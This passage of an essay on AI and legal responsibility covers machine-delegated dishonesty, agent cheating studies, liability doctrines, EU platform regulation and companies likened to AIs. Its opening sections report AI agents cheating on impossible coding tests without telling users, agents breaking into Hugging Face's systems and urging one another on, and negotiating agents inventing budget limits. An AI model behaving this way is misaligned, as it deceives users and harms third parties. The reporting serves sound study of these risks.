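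However, machines leave records. Köbis and colleagues suggest that delegating to a machine may produce more evidence than delegating to a person, and investigators of a human conspiracy don't get a transcript of what each member was thinking. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, had it been running. A supervisor who reads the log could then take the place of the employee who refuses, but only if the supervisor stops the work, which the staff who received the alert in June did not do.

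### Whether training can restore it

Developers can try to make a machine refuse to cheat. Köbis and colleagues tested three messages: a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a ban on misreporting. They put each message either in the background instructions a company gives its model or at the end of the user's request. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating in all six combinations of message and position. The three newer models mostly kept cheating in five of them and stopped only when the ban came at the end of the user's request, where a user who wanted to cheat would have no reason to put it.

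Models have changed since, and now differ widely in how often they cheat. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave five of them 120 attempts each at coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly because a test contradicted the rest of the task. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, and they reported the contradiction in 238 of their 240 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also played a part in the July incident, cheated in 86% of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%.

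This is closer to pure delegation by goal than to a replication of the die-roll study, because nobody asked these models to cheat. The user wants a program that passes its tests and leaves the method to the model. Three of the models cheated, and they clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 27% of those cases. In the rest, the user would have received a passing program without a clear warning of how it passed. The two Claude models show that a machine can stop and report an impossible task, at least when the task is short and little is at stake.

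Agents that work together may also influence one another's restraint. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) put agents in teams with another agent that kept silent, behaved honestly or cheated. Across seven models, 63% of agents cheated beside a silent peer, 56% beside an honest one and 66% beside one that cheated. The effect was much larger for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose rates were 78%, 45% and 98%, in the same order. The same two Claude models never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol always did, but it never read its peer's messages, so its result is not evidence about peer influence.

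The agents in the July incident did influence one another, sometimes encouraging an action and sometimes stopping it. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued when another agent posted "GO". During the same break-in, an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but dropped the idea when another vetoed it as manipulative.

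Training also has to teach a model to recognise harm that isn't obvious. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), people asked a set of AI agents they did not own to run commands and hand over data. The agents agreed to most requests, including one that led them to disclose 124 email records, and refused only those that looked openly suspicious. The spies who split up their work for Claude relied on the same weakness.

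Even a high refusal rate may not prevent harm when any one agent can do the damage. If 1,200 agents each independently refuse 99% of the time, about twelve still go ahead, and the chance that all refuse is roughly six in a million. A human gang may have to give up if its only locksmith quits, but when a few agents declined to attack Hugging Face, hundreds of others remained to do it. OpenAI says the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT product can make agents over a hundred times less likely to break into infrastructure during such a test. A hundredfold cut in 700 attackers would leave seven, although so few might never have organised an attack.

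Whether a dishonest request is refused also depends on the customer, who can choose which machine to use. In a supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues, participants picked an agent after seeing its past die-roll reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and they were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a theoretical model of this kind of choice, in which each type of AI agent becomes common only if enough people adopt it. If a company trains its AI to refuse fraud, users who want fraud can therefore switch to a competitor whose AI will carry it out.

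## Responsibility and law when nobody intended the harm

OpenAI says that no human directed the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face could reasonably reply that somebody should still answer for the break-in. Philosophers call it a *responsibility gap* when it seems that someone should answer for a harm but nobody meets the usual conditions for blame. Such a gap would count towards a pass on the remedy test, because blame is one of the three remedies the test covers. Deterrence might still work, since a law can make a company pay for harm without proof that anyone there intended it.

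### The argument for a gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), an article about machines that keep changing their own rules of behaviour as they learn. The argument is easiest to assess as three premises:

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. When a learning system does harm, nobody who built, sold or used it had enough control or foresight.
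3. The system itself is not the kind of thing anyone can blame.

With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer is responsible for whether it works as specified and the operator for how he uses it. Matthias thought this division fails once the machine learns, leaving nobody to blame for the harm it does, and that society must either give up such machines or accept that gap. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons that choose their own targets in *Killer Robots* (2007). He rules out holding the programmers or the commanding officer responsible, and also the machine, which can't be punished because it can't suffer. Since he believes that a just war requires someone to be responsible for civilian deaths, he concludes that it would be wrong to use these weapons.

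Few people dispute the third premise for present systems. Johannes Himmelreich argues against the second in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019). He claims that commanders control whether an autonomous weapon does harm, and that being in command can be enough to make someone responsible. A company is in a similar position with its ranker because it can switch it off or retrain it.

Controlling the switch doesn't give people foresight, but the second premise is ambiguous about what they have to foresee. A drunk driver doesn't know whom he will hit, but we still blame him because he could foresee hitting somebody. Nobody at a platform could have foreseen a particular vaccine rumour before anyone had written it, so the premise is true of that rumour. But they could have foreseen that a ranker trained on replies would promote false stories of some kind, so the premise is by now false if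 it refers to that kind of harm.

That leaves harms of a kind nobody could have foreseen. Pricing programs that learn to collude may once have belonged here, but Calvano and colleagues published simulations of such collusion in 2020, so a company that uses these programs today has less of an excuse. This kind of gap in responsibility is older than computers, since new medicines also have side effects that nobody could have predicted.

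In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard questions the first premise. Holding people responsible can mean blaming them, asking for their reasons or requiring them to put things right, and these practices don't all need the same degree of foresight. Tigard is right about this, but Matthias is also partly right, because a company can answer for the harm by explaining its ranking weights and paying for the damage, and there may still be nobody who deserves blame.

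Peter Königs, in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), challenges those who believe in responsibility gaps to specify when they occur and why they would matter. The obvious worry is that people will be careless if nobody can blame them. This is less serious if they have other reasons to take care, which depends largely on the law.

### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands*, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996).

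Suppose an analyst at a platform knows that giving replies a high weight when ranking posts promotes health rumours. A colleague who deals with hospitals knows that such rumours are stopping parents from vaccinating their children. The manager who approves the weight knows neither fact. The company has all the information it needs to foresee the harm, but nobody does because the analyst and the colleague never share what they know. An outsider could easily blame the software for the resulting gap in responsibility.

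Law has partial answers to this problem. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) points out that American courts have sometimes convicted companies by adding together what separate employees knew. This doesn't help if no employee knows the missing piece, which may happen when the link between a post and its audience exists only in a network's parameters. A learning system can therefore make the problem of many hands worse.

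### When liability depends on intention

In 2017 a gunman killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul, and the terrorist group ISIS claimed the attack. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an American law against knowingly giving substantial assistance to terrorists. They argued, among other things, that the platforms' recommenders had brought ISIS material to people likely to be interested in it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), describing the algorithms as "agnostic" about content because they matched ISIS videos with likely viewers in the same way as everything else.

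It therefore helped the companies that the ranker did not treat ISIS videos differently from other content. An editor who had picked out ISIS videos for likely recruits would have been in a much worse legal position, even if the same people had seen the same videos. But the case concerned knowing assistance to a crime, and the court also found the link between the platforms and the attack too weak. The court did not decide what care a platform owes to its own users.

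Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, note that much of criminal law, copyright and the law of free speech makes liability depend on a state of mind. They warn that if a program without intentions takes over a person's work, a harm that used to be punishable may no longer be.

One proposal would extend two methods that courts already use. The first treats people as if they had intended a result, as the law does when someone was substantially certain that their act would cause an injury. The second applies an *objective standard*, which measures conduct without regard to what anyone was thinking. People are liable under *negligence* if they failed to take reasonable care, and under *strict liability* however careful they were.

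Ayres and Balkin apply these standards to people and companies, because they regard AI as a technology that some people use and that affects others. A business would answer for what its AI does on its behalf, much as it answers for its employees. It would also be liable for careless design, training or supervision, and anyone hosting a program for public use would have to make it reasonably safe. Nobody should be able to reduce their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an artificial one.

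Ayres and Balkin give the example of a chatbot that invents crimes when a user asks it to list somebody's offences. An American politician who sues over a false statement has to prove that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The rule exists so that fear of lawsuits doesn't drive people out of public debate. A chatbot has no such fear and no political liberty to protect, so Ayres and Balkin would treat it as a possibly defective product. A court would then examine whether its designers had tested it, filtered its output and warned its users.

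Fear of lawsuits can, however, make the company that runs the chatbot too cautious. If it faces a lawsuit over each false sentence about a politician, its safest course is to make the chatbot refuse to discuss politicians, and readers then lose the true answers too. A negligence standard reduces this risk because a careful company isn't liable, but it leaves some people without compensation. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A court in Georgia ruled against him in 2025, partly because he had not shown that the company was negligent.

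### Treating a machine's conduct as intentional

Gervais and Nay think the law can keep the idea of intention and apply it to some of what AI does. In their view, legal intent has never described what went on in someone's mind. In a 1954 Virginia case, a man signed a contract to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court made him sell because his words and conduct had looked serious. Companies have no minds, yet courts convict them of crimes that require intent. American statutes already recognise contracts that "electronic agents" make without human review. So a court could treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for one legal purpose and not for another, and the company behind the system would bear the consequences. Gervais and Nay oppose making the system a legal person.

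One study was designed to show that AI behaviour can look intentional in the ways courts care about. Two AI agents negotiated a software licence in 100 simulated sessions. They reached agreement every time, but made up budget ceilings and cost limits that their instructions didn't contain. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, ran the experiments and did the initial evaluation with little human steering, so the results are more a demonstration than a measurement.

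A buyer's AI agent might falsely tell a seller that a rival has offered the same licence for $80,000, leading the seller to cut his price by $20,000. Fraud normally requires someone to have lied knowingly, and in this case no employee of the buyer did. One proposal would treat the agent's statement as an intentional lie made on the buyer's behalf, so the buyer would be liable for fraud even if it had tested the agent carefully. Under a negligence rule, the seller would have to prove that the testing was careless.

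Gervais and Nay's view is close to that of Ayres and Balkin, and both pairs hold the people and companies behind the machine responsible. Gervais and Nay cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of the view that AI can't have intentions, so responsibility must always lead back to a human. But Ayres and Balkin also want the law to presume that programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what they do.

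Neither proposal is much use for punishing individuals. Gervais and Nay look for *recklessness*, the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in the decision to deploy a machine, and reject attributing guilt to the machine itself. A manager can be reckless without foreseeing the exact harm. Because recklessness requires awareness, it could give companies a reason not to study their own systems. The doctrine of wilful blindness weakens that reason by treating people who deliberately avoid finding something out as if they knew it. Gervais and Nay add that every published finding about how AI agents behave makes ignorance harder to claim.

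### One child under three rules

An invented case shows how much liability depends on the legal rule. Nora, who is thirteen, watches a few weight-loss videos to the end. A one-step ranker predicts that she will watch more of them, and over the next months it shows her hundreds. She develops an eating disorder. Nobody at the company chose the videos or had heard of Nora.

The platform has ten million users of about her age, and each year its feed causes an eating disorder in one in 100,000 of them, or 100 users. Each case does $200,000 of harm. The company could limit how many such videos it shows to children, which would cost it $3 million a year in advertising revenue and prevent 20 of the 100 cases. Suppose for now that everyone can tell which cases the feed caused and which of those the limit would have prevented.

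Nora loses under an intent rule because the engineers wanted viewing time. Attributing intentions to the software doesn't help her, because under Ward and colleagues' definition a one-step ranker intends only the next response. The law often treats near-certain results as intended, and at least one of ten million children was practically certain to fall ill. But American law usually limits that principle to victims who are identifiable or belong to a small group, and the chance that Nora in particular would fall ill was tiny.

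Gervais and Nay suggest a way round this. If a company designs software to maximise the time people spend on it, and the software succeeds by exploiting their weaknesses, they regard the harm as the design goal being carried out. This stretches the meaning of "goal", because the company was aiming for viewing time and would have achieved it just as fully if Nora had watched for as long without becoming ill. On their account, the company is liable because it could have foreseen the illness, so their rule is close to negligence.

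A common test for negligence compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it is expected to prevent. The limit costs $3 million and prevents 20 cases of harm at $200,000 each, or $4 million in total, so a company without it is careless. Nora wins if her case is one of the 20. If the limit had cost $5 million, the company could reasonably have done without it, and she would get nothing. Under strict liability, she wins either way.

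| What the company owes each year | Intent rule | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the limit | Nothing | $4 million (20 cases) | $20 million (100 cases) |
| With the limit | Nothing | Nothing | $16 million (80 cases) |

An intent rule gives the company no legal reason to spend the $3 million. Negligence does, because $3 million is less than $4 million, and so does strict liability, because $19 million (the limit plus the remaining claims) is less than $20 million. These two rules differ in whether they give the company a reason to stop offering the feed to children. Suppose the children's feed earns $15 million a year after paying for the limit. Under negligence the company keeps the $15 million, while 80 children a year fall ill without compensation. Under strict liability it loses $1 million a year and has a reason to close the feed or find a safer design. Ayres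 and Balkin want the law to influence this choice too, because they think it should regulate the decision to use AI in the first place. Strict liability can also lead a company to close a feed that does more good than harm, because the company pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit that other children get from the feed.

The calculation assumed that everyone knew which cases the feed had caused. If ten times as many children develop the disorder for other reasons, as in the earlier example, each patient can show only a one-in-eleven chance that the feed caused their illness. Civil courts normally require the claimant's account to be more likely than not, so on that evidence alone every patient would lose. Strict liability wouldn't help, because it removes the need to prove fault but not cause. Nora might still win if she could show that children who watched as many of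 these videos as she did fell ill more than twice as often as similar children who didn't, because the feed would then probably be the cause in her case.

Actual law does not fit neatly into these three rules. In American law, liability for defective products is often called strict, but courts usually judge design defects by weighing risks against benefits, as they do in negligence cases. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and covers medically recognised psychological harm. It lets courts presume causation when technical complexity makes it too difficult to prove. Claimants must still establish a defect, though presumptions can help in some cases, and courts will have to decide whether a feed of other people's videos counts as a product.

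### European duties to look for risks

A regulator can act without identifying a victim. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes special duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks from the design, operation and use of their services, including their algorithms. These risks include harm to minors, public health and people's physical and mental well-being. Article 35 requires the platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against these risks, which may include changing the recommender system. Both duties apply even if nobody intended the risk, but the Commission can fine a company only if it broke them intentionally or negligently.

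Since 2024, when it opened proceedings against TikTok, the European Commission has applied these duties to what it calls addictive design, and it increased its scrutiny in 2026. The term has no precise definition, according to *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* (Isola, 2026). The paper describes it as a combination of interface features, user data and algorithms that keeps people on a service for as long as possible, partly through unpredictable rewards, as on a slot machine.

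In February 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations breach the Digital Services Act. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the Act makes platforms "responsible for the effects they can have on their users" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". The maximum fine is 6% of the parent company's worldwide turnover, or about $11 billion if ByteDance reached the $186 billion it reportedly hoped for in 2025. In July the Commission made similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram. It wants Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*).

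People had designed all of those interface features, but on 6 November the Commission turned to the ranking itself. It preliminarily found that TikTok's "For You" feed draws people into "rabbit holes", because the more they interact with a kind of video, the more of it they get, even if the videos are about sadness or body image. Officials called this the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations* reports that the Commission says viewing time still outweighs users' requests to see less of something. The Commission suggests, among other changes, that TikTok give those requests more weight and stop using viewing time as a signal.

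This amounts to an official demand for a different objective. It is a more direct remedy than a fine for harm already done, and it covers cases like Nora's in which nobody can prove the cause. It also rests on weaker evidence than a court would need to decide one child's case. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* says that the design "can be harmful", which is a claim about risk. TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026), and they were still preliminary in early November 2026. The re-ranked Twitter feeds showed that stated preferences are also a partial measure, so TikTok would need to test the new feed.

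The duty to assess risks under Article 34 also weakens the second premise of the gap argument, because it gives companies some of the knowledge they are assumed to lack. Martin reports that TikTok's own assessments had identified some of the problems, though the Commission says the company failed to analyse them properly. A company that has recorded a risk can no longer claim that nobody foresaw it, so harm that continues afterwards is more likely to fail the cause test.

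Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Because the effect is enough, a company can break the law without aiming to distort anyone's behaviour, and according to the Act's preamble, it need not have intended the harm either. But manipulative techniques must still be "purposefully" manipulative, so it is unclear whether the ban covers a manipulative strategy that a program learned by itself.

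A second ban in the same article fits Nora's case better. It covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, again with the objective or effect of distorting their behaviour, and it doesn't contain the word "purposefully". The platform's lawyers could reply that software that only predicts what children will watch doesn't exploit anything, and that showing Nora videos didn't materially distort her behaviour.

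### American verdicts and settlements

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents American courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post. Claimants have overcome this by suing over the design of the service. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), TikTok's feed had shown a child a video of a dangerous dare, the "Blackout Challenge". A federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect the recommendation because it was TikTok's own expressive activity. Gervais and Nay read this as a sign that courts are becoming less willing to treat recommenders as neutral tools. In *Taamneh*, by contrast, content-neutral ranking helped the companies' case, although the two courts were answering different legal questions.

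In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million in the first of the addiction cases to reach a jury. In June, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

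A second trial would have tested the claims of two teenagers who said they began using YouTube as early as age three. They blamed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll for compulsive habits, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). TikTok, YouTube and Meta settled, and Snap followed during jury selection in November (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*), so there was no second verdict.

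Appeals courts have not yet settled whether social media companies are liable for harm to young users. In August the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability but does not give companies a right to avoid a trial. It did not decide whether they are liable, and 3,137 cases were then pending in the consolidated federal proceedings, according to Hamit (2026), in *US appeals court dismisses Meta, TikTok appeals in youth social media lawsuits*. In November a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts, according to Curley (2026), in *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. The companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict young people.

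The sums at stake are large enough to deter companies, even without final rulings. State attorneys general resolved their case against Meta on 26 August for $17.1 billion, according to *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026). The Korea Times puts the value at up to $18 billion and says that Meta agreed to change Instagram and Facebook. About 9,800 other claims are pending in state and federal courts, according to *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million* (Morris), which relies on anonymous sources for the size of recent settlements. If each claim cost $2 million, near the bottom of the settlement range in that report, the total would be $19.6 billion.

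These cases are weaker evidence about automated harm than they look. People designed autoplay and infinite scroll to keep users watching, and many claimants allege that the companies knowingly sought to addict children. A verdict on those facts is about human-driven harm and doesn't show how a jury would treat a company whose network had learned, without anyone's knowledge, to show weight-loss videos to girls like Nora.

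### Less outrage at algorithms

Lawsuits and fines usually begin with someone angry enough to complain. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2023), Yochanan Bigman and colleagues report eight studies of how people react to sex discrimination in hiring. The participants, who included members of the public and technology workers, were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a human recruiter had. They were also less likely to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable.

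Bigman and colleagues attribute the difference to motive, since people are less likely to see prejudice in a program than in a recruiter. They also found that companies got less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality than when employees did. In six experiments published in 2022, Liying Xu, Feng Yu and Kaiping Peng similarly found that people had less desire to punish discrimination by an algorithm than by a person, though that desire was stronger when the algorithm seemed more human.

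These results complicate the philosopher John Danaher's 2016 prediction that robots would leave a *retribution gap*, in which people want to punish someone for a harm but find nobody who deserves it. If Bigman and colleagues are right, the wish to punish may itself be weaker. That would make a gap easier to tolerate, but it would also reduce the pressure on companies to fix the fault.

Blame may also depend on who gains from shifting it. Mengchen Dong and Konrad Bocian (2024) found in *Responsibility Gaps and Self-Interest Bias* that people attribute moral responsibility to AI for their own transgressions but not for other people's. A manager may therefore sincerely blame the algorithm for harm that customers blame on the manager.

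The hiring studies asked people to judge described cases, usually with nothing at stake for themselves. A parent whose child has fallen ill may react quite differently. If people's anger depends on perceived motive, claimants' lawyers have good reason to tell juries what a company's staff knew and wanted. If nobody at the company knew about the harm, the lawyers couldn't make that argument, and the victims might get less sympathy for the same injury.

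## The objection that companies and markets already do this

When those lawyers tell a jury what a company's staff wanted, they treat the company as the source of the harm and the software as its equipment. Many writers think this is accurate as well as good tactics. Companies, markets and government offices have pursued narrow objectives on a huge scale for centuries, and have hurt people without any of their members meaning to. On this view, a recommender is a tool that such a company uses to pursue its objective, so the harm it causes is of an old kind.

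The argument also has to assume that a tool never changes the kind of harm its owner does. This is true of a fraudster who buys online advertisements instead of posting letters, but the dispute is over whether it is true of a company whose ranking algorithm selects a rumour that nobody there has read. Supporters of the argument therefore have to show that organisations did this kind of harm before they had computers.

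### Companies as slow machines

In his 2017 talk *Dude, you broke the Future!*, the novelist Charles Stross called companies "very old, very slow" AIs. He starts from the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns all the metal it can reach into them, whatever that does to people. Stross thinks we already live with such machines. Whatever a company sells, it has to bring in revenue or go bust, and it can replace any employee, even the chief executive. His main example is the car industry, together with the oil, road-building and insurance businesses around it. Road accidents kill about 1.25 million people a year, and presumably nobody at a car company wants any of those deaths.

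One might reply that companies consist of people with consciences. Ted Chiang, another science fiction writer, addressed this in a BuzzFeed essay the same year, excerpted in the blog post *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses* (2022). Chiang accepts that the people in charge of a company can presumably ask whether its goal is a good one. But he says capitalism doesn't reward them for asking, and pushes them to replace their own idea of what is good with "whatever the market decides". If he is right, their consciences make little difference to what the company does.

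In *The Handover* (2023), the political theorist David Runciman extends the comparison to states. He regards modern states and companies as artificial agents, partly because the same design works in places as different as Denmark and South Korea, whoever fills the posts. They have made people richer and longer-lived, but have also brought global wars and colonial exploitation. However, he suggests that AI could be different, because states and companies have so far been unable to escape entirely from their human make-up, and thinking machines may change that.

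### Harm without a goal

Stross assumes that companies have something to maximise. The political scientist Henry Farrell makes the case without that assumption in *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023). He builds on an idea that the statistician Cosma Shalizi calls "a long-held semi-crank notion" in *On Shoggothim* (2023). Shoggoths are shapeless monsters in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, and a popular cartoon shows a language model as a shoggoth behind a smiling mask. Farrell and Shalizi think markets and bureaucracies are shoggoths too. These systems have no intentions, but they condense what millions of people know into something simple enough to use. A car maker doesn't need to know how anyone mines lithium, only what a battery costs. The price leaves out nearly everything else, including what happens to a worker who loses her job when the price changes.

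*AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) gives an example from nineteenth-century Chicago, where merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners, who bought from farmers, mixed just enough good grain into poorer grain for the whole lot to qualify for a better grade. The farmers felt somebody was stealing from them, but found it hard to organise against what looked like a technical standard.

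A far worse example comes from Maoist China, where provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and over 30 million people starved. No harm traced to a feed comes close to this. Institutions can therefore optimise a bad measure on a catastrophic scale without software.

In both examples, somebody knew that the grade or the figure was misleading, but the philosopher Iris Marion Young was interested in harms that can happen without dishonesty. In *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011 after her death, she imagines Sandy, a single mother who has to move out because a developer has bought her building. Flats near her job cost too much, so she looks further out and spends her savings on a car to get to work. When she finds a flat, the landlord asks for three months' rent in advance, which she no longer has. She and her children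 may become homeless, even though everyone she dealt with obeyed the law and some of them were kind.

This is *structural harm*, which results from the combined effect of many ordinary actions, none of them recognisably wrong. (Young's own term, structural injustice, is narrower and covers social processes that put large groups at systematic risk of domination or deprivation while other people benefit.) A feed can cause structural harm too. A user replies to a post that annoys her, a politician notices which of his posts get replies, an engineer gives replies a high weight because they seem to show interest, and an advertiser buys space where people spend time. If the country becomes more hostile as a result, the harm came about much as Sandy's trouble did. Structural harm can occur even when nobody has done their job badly, whereas in the problem of many hands some official may have been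 careless.

### Two million accounts at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, set sales targets for its branch staff and paid bonuses to those who met them. Staff could meet a target by opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for. According to a 2016 order from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, the bank's own analysis found that staff opened 1,534,280 deposit accounts between May 2011 and July 2015 that customers may not have authorised (CFPB, 2016). Mortgage Daily adds 565,443 credit card applications. Staff also made up PINs and email addresses to enrol people in online banking, according to PYMNTS's *Comptroller Sanctions Wells Fargo; CFPB Fines It $100 Million*.

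An employee moved some of the customer's money from her existing account into a new one so that the new account would count, and the employee got credit for the sale. The customer might then have to pay an overdraft fee because the money was no longer in her original account, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Fines Wells Fargo $100 Million*.

| | Wells Fargo branches | A feed that ranks by engagement |
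|---|---|---|
| What the company wants | Customers who use more of its services | Revenue and contented users |
| What it measures | Accounts and cards opened | Clicks, replies and viewing time |
| Who or what looks for ways to raise the measure | Thousands of employees | A trained model and a ranker |
| What rewards success | Extra pay | A higher score, and retraining on the results |
| What the search turns up | Accounts nobody asked for | Posts that provoke people, true or not |
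| Who bears the cost | Customers | Readers, and people they affect |
| Who knows about each harmful act | The employee who did it | Possibly nobody |

The first six rows match well. The match includes Goodhart's law, because the number of accounts stopped tracking the business it was meant to measure. About 85,000 of the deposit accounts incurred about $2 million in fees, and about 14,000 of the cards incurred $403,145. That averages about $1.14 for each of the 2.1 million accounts and cards. The bank was rewarding its staff for sales that brought in almost nothing, and it then paid $185 million in penalties to two federal regulators and the city and county of Los Angeles.

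The last row doesn't match, because every false account needed an employee who knew that the customer hadn't asked for it. In 2020 the bank paid $3 billion to settle federal criminal and civil investigations, and admitted that senior managers of its branch business knew of such practices as early as 2002. The scandal therefore fails the cause test, unlike the ranker's vaccine rumour.

Road deaths and Sandy's eviction are better examples for the objection, because neither required anyone to know that a particular act was harmful. They show that harm nobody wants existed long before computers. But they don't change the conclusion about the vaccine rumour, because its closest human-made counterpart is a story that an editor has read.

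### Whether the people inside make a difference

Unlike the parameters of a ranking algorithm, a company's employees can refuse an order, argue with it or tell a newspaper. Some at Wells Fargo talked to reporters. In December 2013 the *Los Angeles Times* described the pressure on the bank's employees to sell, and the city of Los Angeles sued the bank in 2015.

Still, this safeguard worked slowly and usually failed. Thousands of employees took part, according to the CFPB's *Hundreds of thousands of accounts secretly created by Wells Fargo Bank employees*. The bank reportedly dismissed about 5,300 people. If they had opened all the suspect accounts and applied for all the cards, they would have averaged almost 400 each, so many others probably took part too, unless many of the suspect accounts were genuine.

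Experiments also show people complying for reasons other than the few cents at stake in the die-roll study. In a 1966 study by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues, a stranger claiming to be a doctor telephoned 22 hospital nurses and ordered twice the maximum dose printed on a drug's label. Twenty-one were ready to give it when an observer stopped them. But in a similar 1977 study by Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson, the nurses knew the drug well and could talk to colleagues, and only two of the eighteen were ready to obey. People seem to be a much better safeguard when they understand what they are doing and can discuss it. An organisation can remove both conditions, as the company did when it gave its editors a script.

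Automation can also remove people from a company. *AI as Social Technology* quotes Dean Ball, who later drafted the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, on how a chief executive's orders lose some fidelity at every level of management. With AI agents, he wrote, managers will be able to say "jump" and millions of agents will ask how high. Ball presents this as a gain in control, but orders presumably lose some of their fidelity because staff object to them. Farrell and Shalizi doubt that it would go so smoothly. Much of a bureaucracy's work is staff adjusting to one another and balancing goals that have no common measure, and optimisation offers no objective way to do that. Even so, a company that replaced half its staff with agents would have half as many people who could refuse an order. The more a company automates, the better Stross's comparison fits it, but only because the company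 is losing these people, who used to help set it apart from a machine.

Companies also act more slowly than software. Wells Fargo's staff opened about 1,000 suspect deposit accounts a day. A ranker that fills 100 million feeds a day with thirty posts each would make 1,000 bad choices a day if it chose wrongly once in every three million posts. Stross concedes that the law copes even worse with true AIs than with companies, because AIs change too fast. His example of a slow law is the European rule requiring websites to warn visitors about cookies, which took effect in 2011 but which he thinks would have been useful in the mid-1990s.

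Markets and bureaucracies mostly deal with people by category, with one price for all buyers or one rule for all widows. A good salesman adapts his pitch to each customer, but he sees only a few customers a day. A ranker adapts what it shows to every user at once, which makes it harder for victims to find one another. Two people harmed by their feeds may have seen no posts in common, whereas the Chicago farmers all faced the same grades, and two Wells Fargo customers who compared statements could notice the same kind of unexplained account.

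Finally, the members of an organisation need the same things as the people it harms, such as clean air, sleep and safe children, but these shared needs restrain them unreliably. Stross mentions leaded petrol, which governments banned because it was poisoning people. The managers who sold it and their families breathed the same air. Shared needs probably protect better against sudden disasters than against slow harm spread thinly over everybody, and much of the harm people attribute to feeds is of the second kind.

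### How far the comparison stretches

Chiang used the comparison to dismiss fears about superintelligent AI. He argued that technology billionaires expect a machine to stop at nothing because that is how they run their own companies. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018) agrees that companies resemble such a machine. He says that everyone at Facebook knows offline friendships matter, yet the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. But he denies that the resemblance is evidence against the danger. He points out that a fusion power plant would resemble a star, and the existence of stars doesn't show that nobody will ever build such a plant.

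Alexander also warns against taking the comparison too far, with good reason. A company can work on many problems at once, but its solution to any one of them is seldom better than the best idea that one of its people can think of and the others can recognise. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of about 50,000 people, who played over the internet and voted on each move. An ordinary chess program can now beat Kasparov and would surely beat the crowd. We can therefore learn little from the history of companies about a machine that can out-think all the people supervising it, though we can learn more about recommenders, which predict clicks well and can do little else.

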